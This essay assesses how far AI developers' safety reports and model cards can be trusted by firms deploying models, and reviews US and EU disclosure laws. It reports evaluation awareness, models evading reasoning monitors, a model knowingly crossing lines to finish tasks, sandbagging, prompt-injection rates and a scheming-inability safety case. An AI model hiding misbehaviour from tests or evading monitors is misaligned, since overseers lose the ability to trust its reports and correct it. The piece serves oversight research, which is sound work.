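xAI adds a fixed safety prompt to every conversation on its API and puts the deployer's instructions after it. A firm that builds on Grok 4 Fast therefore starts with rules against serious crimes already in place. But the prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception, and xAI measured how much one would help. It used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model states what it believes when someone presses it to lie. The model was dishonest in 47% of cases. When xAI added a short passage telling it to answer truthfully and not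 mislead the user, the rate fell to 21%.

The same passage helped much less when xAI turned off the model's reasoning, the working-out it does before it answers. Dishonesty fell only from 63% to 54%. If a firm turned reasoning off to give shoppers faster replies, the better figures, measured with reasoning on, would no longer apply to its product. xAI recommends keeping reasoning on and adding the passage where truthfulness matters most.

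Tools also allow misuse that a chat test doesn't cover. With xAI's safety prompt, Grok 4 Fast answered almost none of the harmful requests in ordinary conversation. On a test of malicious agent tasks, which require using software as well as writing text, its answer rate was 8%. A conversation score alone would understate the risk of an agent with access to payments.

The software around the model also affects how well it resists prompt injection. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was nearly immune in Anthropic's "own software". The customer-service firm would have to test its own agent, which reads different material and may present it to the model differently. If Opus 5.5 follows instructions inside text that users have pasted, Anthropic's guide suggests marking that text. A developer's test can't show whether a deployer has done this.

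Some deployers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This changes the model, so the original tests cover only the version before fine-tuning. If the firm trained its agent on thousands of chats in which staff approved refunds quickly, the agent might learn both the shop's tone and a habit of approving refunds it should question.

A firm may also rent the model from a cloud company instead of the developer. The surrounding system could then differ even if the weights are identical. For instance, Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 applies on "most interfaces", so a customer would need to check whether its host offers the fallback and, if not, what happens to a blocked request.

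### Updates after launch

A few months after a firm tests its product, the model, its filters or its default settings may have changed. Four API changes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can break existing software. Thinking is also always on in Opus 5.5, but some firms had turned it off in Opus 5 to save time.

Anthropic expects most existing prompts to work well on the new model, but it advises developers to retest the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. "High" doesn't mean the same amount of thinking on both models, and a firm that keeps its old setting should expect longer turns and more output. If it also keeps a length limit set for Opus 5 with thinking off, the new model's thinking may use up that limit and cut off the reply. A shopper could then receive half an explanation about a refund, even though the model had worked out the rest correctly.

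The safety documents also change. OpenAI's October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna includes two tests, MentalHealthBench and the blocker deception test, that were not in the original GPT-6 Astra card from the month before. A firm could not have used the two documents to compare Sol or Luna with Astra on either test.

Developers can also release an update without repeating the most demanding tests. Google DeepMind, for example, doesn't repeat its early warning evaluations for minor changes. This saves a lot of work, but a minor change in general ability could still alter how an agent words a refusal or when it asks for confirmation. A deployer would have to rerun its own tests to notice such a change.

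### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt, filters and monitoring, and the developer usually has no practical way to see or stop misuse. If the customer-service firm chose such a model, it would have to supply every safeguard beyond the model's own training.

In return, the firm could keep the exact weights it had tested for as long as it liked, and no developer could tighten the filters or retire the model without the firm's agreement. Outside researchers could also run their tests on the same weights.

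The documents are often much thinner, though. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had model cards, and 376 had cards with safety-specific fields. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained, so a widely used model is hardly more likely to have a thorough card.

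Even these figures may overstate what the cards cover. The researchers searched for keywords, including "capabilities", which they listed under both information security and CBRN, the two categories they found most often. A card that only advertised a model's capabilities could therefore count towards both.

Chae and colleagues criticise two gaps in model cards. Many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safety training fails. Cards also seldom disclose which other models were used to develop the one they describe. A developer may train a new model on text written by another company's model, or use that model to grade answers, and the new model can pick up that model's refusal habits and mistakes. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem".

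Chae and colleagues argue that better cards would not be enough, because cards don't bind the people who read them. An acceptable use policy sets rules, but these are hard to enforce unless the licence includes them. About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights and leave little room for such rules. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, mostly use the Apache 2.0 licence, and their usage policy is on a website that the model cards don't mention, so a deployer could read both the card and the licence without learning that the policy exists. They propose a revised Apache licence with the policy attached, so that the card, licence and policy agree.

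The proposed safety card first lists the base model, any models that supplied training data or feedback, and the methods used for safety training. Developers would then record how the model responds to harmful requests that are made directly, rephrased, framed as role-play or built up over several messages. They would also record the minimum effort needed to bypass the safeguards, whether a little extra training can weaken them, and what nobody has tested. Scores on standard safety benchmarks are optional.

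According to a section on adapted models, the results apply "only to this specific release", and anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model should test it again and replace or update the card. The retest should at least include a spot check of the most important safety scenarios. Following this advice would help with a common problem on sites like Hugging Face, where a customer may download an adapted model with a card that still describes the original.

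The paper acknowledges the objection that developers would fill in the card to their own advantage, and suggests outside audits and checks by the hosting platforms. It also answers the complaint that compulsory disclosures often fail to help ordinary consumers by arguing that people who download models are more technically capable. That is probably true of a company with its own machine learning team, but a small shop that installs a free model on a contractor's advice may get much less from the card. The section on origins would be especially hard for the shop to use, because knowing which company's model wrote the training data wouldn't show the shop how often its agent will promise a refund by mistake.

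## How far can the reported results be trusted?

Outsiders can check what a launch document discloses without access to the model, so researchers who grade these documents often start there. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) looked for eleven kinds of information in 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias, and only about 20% covered interpretability, which concerns why a model produces the outputs it does. Interpretability is the only safety-critical category clearly below 50% in their figures, although the researchers write that such categories often fall below that level. Many cards mentioned safety evaluation without describing it in any detail, which was a larger problem than missing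 categories.

The cards also used 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about how to use the model. A deployer who looks for the same heading in two cards could easily conclude that one lacks information it contains under a different name.

Mamirov and colleagues then scored 50 models, including some from the large developers. They used software to search for public documents and three language models to judge whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Hallucination, worth four points per model, was among the topics on which models lost the most points. Together, the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 available points, or 62%. On deception, they lost 74% of the available points.

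These scores measure how complete the documents are, so a developer that describes a poor test at length would score higher than one that summarises an excellent test in a sentence. The scores also depend on which evidence is used. According to Mamirov and colleagues, the May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index used information that developers supplied directly, which may be fuller than anything a customer can find.

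Specialists need more detail than a general score can give. McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, because reports often lacked the information a third party would need to vouch for a test's quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. Developers can use it as a checklist before publishing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the published report.

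*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three came out before STREAM existed, so any gaps show what developers left out when they had no list to follow. The paper notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that publishing details would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't help a deployer worried about false answers or prompt injection.

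### What a small number of tests can show

Even when a test is fully described, its result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, completed none of Google's 13 end-to-end cyberattack challenges. If each challenge were an independent try with the same chance of success, a model with a 21% chance would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, a score of zero therefore rules out only success rates above about 21%.

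The same calculation gives a range for other results with no failures or no successes:

| Result | Score | True rate compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: complete cyberattacks | 0 of 13 | Up to about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5: successful prompt injections in a browser | 0 of 129 | Up to about 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: successful prompt injections in a restricted coding environment | 0 of 200 | Up to about 1.5% |
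| GPT-6.2 Astra: complete attacks on the Zero Energy network | 12 of 12 | At least about 78% |

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tries, provided that number is fairly large. A developer would need about 300 tries without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. If the customer-service firm tried 20 refund conversations and all went well, its agent could still be mishandling one in seven.

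Real challenges are not independent, however. Google wrote its 13 with one partner, and many of them may depend on the same skill, such as keeping track of a long plan. If all 13 do, a model without that skill would fail every one, and Google would learn little more from 13 failures than from one. The score might then rise suddenly once a later model had the skill. AISI saw a jump of this kind on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack and GPT-6 Astra nearly always did. All of those runs used the same network, so they are strong evidence about Zero Energy but weaker evidence about other networks.

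The challenges are also not a random sample of real-world attacks. A thousand more challenges by the same people would narrow the range in the table without making the result more representative. The problem is worse for prompt injection because an attacker who finds a method that works will keep using it. A determined attacker could therefore succeed against Opus 5 more often than the reported 2.3%.

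### Elicitation

A low score may also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Elicitation is the attempt to bring this out through better prompts, more tools or repeated attempts. It can change a result greatly, as it did when attackers had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 instead of one. Google, which made 75 attempts per cybersecurity challenge, tried much harder to elicit capabilities than the two experts who used short, open-ended prompts to ask GPT-6.2 Astra for new biological threats.

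Outside testers often have too little time for strong elicitation. In June, METR (2026) described its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 as preliminary. It ran the model through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, because Mythos 5 did too well, solving some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved.

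METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend among earlier models and on a little further evidence from Anthropic. METR also noticed that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task. Although these observations came from a test of research ability, a deployer would probably find them more useful than the conclusion about automating research.

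A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2's scores had slipped slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High biology threshold. Mowshowitz mentioned sandbagging as a general concern, but made clear that the scores had not led him to suspect it. A small decline could easily have other causes, and OpenAI treated both models as High regardless.

### Evaluation awareness

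Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real. Its measured failure rate would be 1%, but its failure rate with customers would be 10% if it never mistook real work for a test.

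Developers have acknowledged in this year's system cards that models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 card that rates of this evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized", as they had been for Claude Opus 4.8. Testers often look for awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they will miss it if the model recognises a test without writing that it has. Anthropic therefore added more detailed measurements and also examined the model's internal activity. The internal activity suggested that when Mythos 5 did something reckless to finish a user's task, it was aware that it was crossing a line.

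OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the AI news site Transformer. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate of test awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

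In its September revision of the Astra card, OpenAI explained which tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because good behaviour on a test that resembles the training may only reflect that training. OpenAI also advised readers to weigh any absence of failures against the failures that remained, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

By November, OpenAI had found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as awareness increases, so similar alignment scores across two generations would mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible if awareness improves a model's behaviour in tests. His prediction that future Astras will always know when they are being tested, unless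 OpenAI changes course, goes further than the evidence, because more signs of awareness could also mean that the model writes down its suspicions more often.

A model's awareness of being tested probably distorts tests of conduct more than tests of knowledge. A model that detects signs of a test can obey a spending limit it would otherwise break, but detecting the test doesn't supply facts the model lacks. Realistic tests should reduce this distortion. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, for example, is presumably harder to recognise as a test than an invented story about a model with a chance to escape. The customer-service firm therefore has more reason to trust results from ordinary-looking work, even when a contrived scenario has produced a more impressive number.

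### Outside testers

A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Outside testers can correct for this if they have enough access and are free to report what they find. Google did not name most of the outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro, so readers can't look up their record or ask them whether Google summarised their findings fairly. Anthropic named AISI as the source of some cybersecurity results in the Claude Opus 5 card. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, it wrote that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own view of how much the model could accelerate AI research. But "consistent" can describe strong or weak evidence. In June, for example, METR found the Mythos 5 results consistent with ordinary progress but could not rule out something greater.

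SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published its own account of its tests, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio says it got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI supplied several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards, so SecureBio could see whether a refusal came from the model itself or from the filters around it.

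When OpenAI turned off the filters, SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused in the same situation. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap would have mattered mainly if someone had found a way around the filters. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product before launch. The updated version's perfect score is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI already knew which behaviour SecureBio had found.

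Outsiders can also examine a company's internal safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR had not verified the repairs.

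### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has sometimes accepted the conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed about the risk but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's wording, small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

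METR accepted the Risk Report's conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. A reader who checks only whether outsiders endorsed the conclusion would miss this, and the later evidence can't have justified the decision to release the model.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

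Part of the disagreement was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out nearly all the uncertainty.

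METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its November review. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

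This range covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. With other reasonable methods, the estimate fell between 1.1 and 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 1.9 figure therefore measures the acceleration from all causes, and AI's own contribution is probably smaller.

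METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. Anthropic did not pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public has no outside estimate of the division.

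### Redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

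Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it argued more broadly for keeping some safety work private, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Its approach is to give independent evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

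This arrangement is reasonable for information that would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how to train a better model, for example, could speed up the progress that worries METR. The arrangement works less well when the redactions remove the evidence for the main finding, because readers then have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

Anthropic declined to give the full report to Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee that covers business and science, citing the report's commercial value to competitors. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that this was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning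 reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more forgiving. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the report to be released at all. He thought the US Congress should see the full version and supported a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential access seems right. Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the full report from a small group of readers who can keep it confidential. Even so, the full report might not settle the matter for them. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

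Outside review does not always lead to redaction. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's misalignment section in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication, but it did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. In the November study, Anthropic showed METR far more but let the public see a smaller share of the important information.

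A company that controls evaluators' access also has some influence over whether they criticise it. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest, but they may still need the company's goodwill to do their next study. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### A review from outside the company

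Reviewers who don't rely on a developer's cooperation usually have to work from published material. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro this way in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

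Google argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm inside the company: stealth equal to that of the most skilled people, and at least a basic awareness of its situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. If the argument is sound, Google doesn't have to prove that the model is well-intentioned, which would be much harder.

The reviewers praised Google for setting out its argument explicitly and releasing the tests, but they also found serious gaps. Google had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and it was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and memory. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research.

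They objected mainly to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change passed ordinary checks without anyone trying to hide it.

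The CrowdStrike example is the better one, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were also accidents, whereas Google's argument was about a model that deliberately pursues its own aims. Such a model would still have to get its harmful change past whoever reviewed it, which might take some stealth. But it might need to succeed only once, and the examples give no reason to think this would take the skill of the best human deceivers.

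Barrett and colleagues also asked how long a safety case should remain valid. Developers want models to understand their own situation better because this makes the models more useful, so ordinary product development may undermine the safety case. They recommended that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Doing the same would improve a critical-capabilities report, since deployers could then tell which later discoveries should change their view of a model.

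Their work shows that outsiders can do a lot without privileged access when a developer publishes its reasoning. But they could not have found the gap that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra by reading alone, because finding it required running the model.

### Models that never reach customers

Customers normally see launch documents only for released models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. That is some evidence that such tests can stop a release, which should increase confidence in the models that pass. It also means that published results come from a selected group of models, so they are a poor guide to how often training produces a model its developer considers unsafe.

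Choosing which version of a model to release by its test results can also make that version look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each of which misbehaves in 2% of cases, and tests each on 100 cases. Any one version has about a 13% chance of showing no failures, but there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, customers will see no reported failures for a model that misbehaves in 2% of cases. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose GPT-6.2 Astra in this way. A developer can largely avoid the problem by testing the chosen version again on new cases and publishing that result, along with the number of versions it tried.

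## What must developers publish, and what must they tell deployers?

The law now decides part of what a developer must disclose about a frontier model, and to whom. A developer may have to publish information, report it to a government in confidence, or give it to the companies that build on the model. These duties are easy to confuse because the same test result can fall under all three. But a regulator may receive a detailed account of a model's failures while customers get a one-page summary.

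### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers' first promises to publish safety reports were voluntary. At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies agreed to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the best then available. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote what Google agreed each report should cover: safety evaluations, limitations that affect where the model is suitable, effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Almost all of this information would have been useful to deployers.

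In October 2023 Google also accepted a G7 code of conduct that included public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined other companies in promising to be open about how they assess risks and whether outsiders take part. The Seoul pledge exempted information that would increase risk if published, or whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the benefit of publishing it. Companies were still supposed to share the more detailed information with their home governments.

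In the passages Nolan and Kahn quote, none of these pledges sets a date for the report or offers customers more than the public would get.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 tested these promises. Google called the model its most capable but published no model card with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a card. It had also not answered directly when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

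Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, three weeks after releasing the model. The card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw it as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he particularly objected to the lack of results from red-teaming, such as attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. He suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or that it might have adopted a policy of holding back results until a model was available to all its users.

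Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. It was still calling the model a "preview", and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version. It said it would publish such a report "once per model family".

Bankston's first explanation was a guess, since a late report does not show that the tests were late. But Google's defence is weak from a deployer's point of view. The public could already use the preview, and Google was promoting it to American college students. A firm that built a product on it in March faced the same risks as with a "final" model. Bankston also worried that one report per model family would leave out versions that Google had fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity.

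By 9 May, Google had expanded the card to include results on dangerous capabilities. The model had not reached any CCL, but Google was testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards in response to the cybersecurity alert. Google also told deployers that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could still sound "preachy". It reported that the rate of text safety policy violations was 8.6 percentage points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this result was harder to use because Google didn't give either model's rate.

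OpenAI and Meta also published late or little that spring. OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing the model's system card, and it issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Bankston concluded that lawmakers would have to write clear requirements and enforce them, and California did so within six months.

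### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law calls this release "deploying" the model, so the duty falls on the company that trained it, not on the customer-service firm.

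Every developer of a frontier model must include:

- its website, and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A "large" frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework
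- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to follow the framework for this model

A developer may put all of this in a system card or model card, and most of the cards described earlier contain far more. The basic items would fit on one page. The customer-service firm would want to read the intended uses and restrictions, because these may determine whether it can give the model power over refunds. The list of languages is less useful, because a developer has to list Finnish if the model supports it but doesn't have to report whether the model makes more mistakes in Finnish.

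The risk summaries cover only catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve weapons, a model's escape from control, or crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without supervision. An agent giving every shopper the wrong deadline for returns would not qualify. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework. This ban would not cover exaggerated claims about a model's factual accuracy, though other laws might.

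SB 53 would still have changed some of what happened in 2025. If Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a report by the day it released the model. Calling the release a preview would probably not have exempted Google, since the only relevant exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing on GPT-4.1 would also have failed if that model exceeded the threshold, because the threshold depends on the computing power used in training, not on how a model compares with the company's others. But Bankston might have found the reports meagre, because the law requires only a summary of the results, and a developer could describe the outsiders' involvement in a sentence without revealing what they found.

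The rules are less clear about model updates. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a change that breaks a deployer's product might not meet the developer's test. The rule for changes to the framework itself is firmer, because a large developer must publish any material modification, with its reasons, within 30 days. A reader who finds that a threshold has changed between two system cards can therefore look for the developer's explanation.

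Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. These provisions don't give customers a right to request the unredacted versions.

Separately, every three months, large developers must normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027, so a deployer may learn that an incident happened without learning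 which model was involved.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is now nearly the same as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened a veto unless the legislature replaced the whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of SB 53 and kept several parts of the original Act. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Summaries of the Act written before the amendments may describe duties that no longer exist.

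The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires the same contents in a transparency report, so one system card should satisfy both states. New York is stricter about incidents. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement every two years identifying their owners and contacts, and help pay for running the scheme.

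A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The Act gives the customer-service firm no right to sue over a missing or misleading report, though the firm keeps its rights under other laws. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so the duties could still grow.

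### What the EU requires for companies that build on a model

Unlike the two state laws, the EU's AI Act requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or an AI system and offers it, or puts it into use, under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. The customer-service firm would therefore be a provider of an AI system, and the shops that use its agent would be deployers.

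Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation and make it available to providers who intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The rule doesn't require the developer to give the shops anything directly, so they would have to ask the firm.

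Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out the minimum information that developers must give companies integrating their models. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence and the release date. The developer must describe how the model interacts with outside software, what instructions and tools a company needs to integrate it, and how long its inputs and outputs can be. The developer must also disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, and give information about the data used for training and testing.

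The list does not include test results. The developer must put those in separate technical documentation, which it gives to the EU's AI Office or national authorities when they ask. The annex therefore entitles the customer-service firm to know how many parameters a model has, but not how often the model invents an answer. The firm could argue that it needs some failure rates to have a good understanding of the model's limitations. That seems a fair reading of Article 53, especially as the annex sets only a minimum. But the article also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer could refuse on those grounds.

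The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to keep model documentation up to date and provide the relevant parts to downstream companies. Within 14 days of a request, they must supply enough information for those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, according to the law firm Kennedys. DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models* explains that signatories are encouraged to consider publishing the documentation but don't have to. A company that checks only a developer's website may therefore miss information it could have requested.

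Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A shop that downloads a small open model may have only the public model card to rely on.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act.

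### The report that goes to the AI Office

Customers have no right to see the most detailed document under the Code, the Safety and Security Model Report. Developers of models with systemic risk commit to give this report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the report covers the identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so the customer-service firm does not have to write such a report about its agent.

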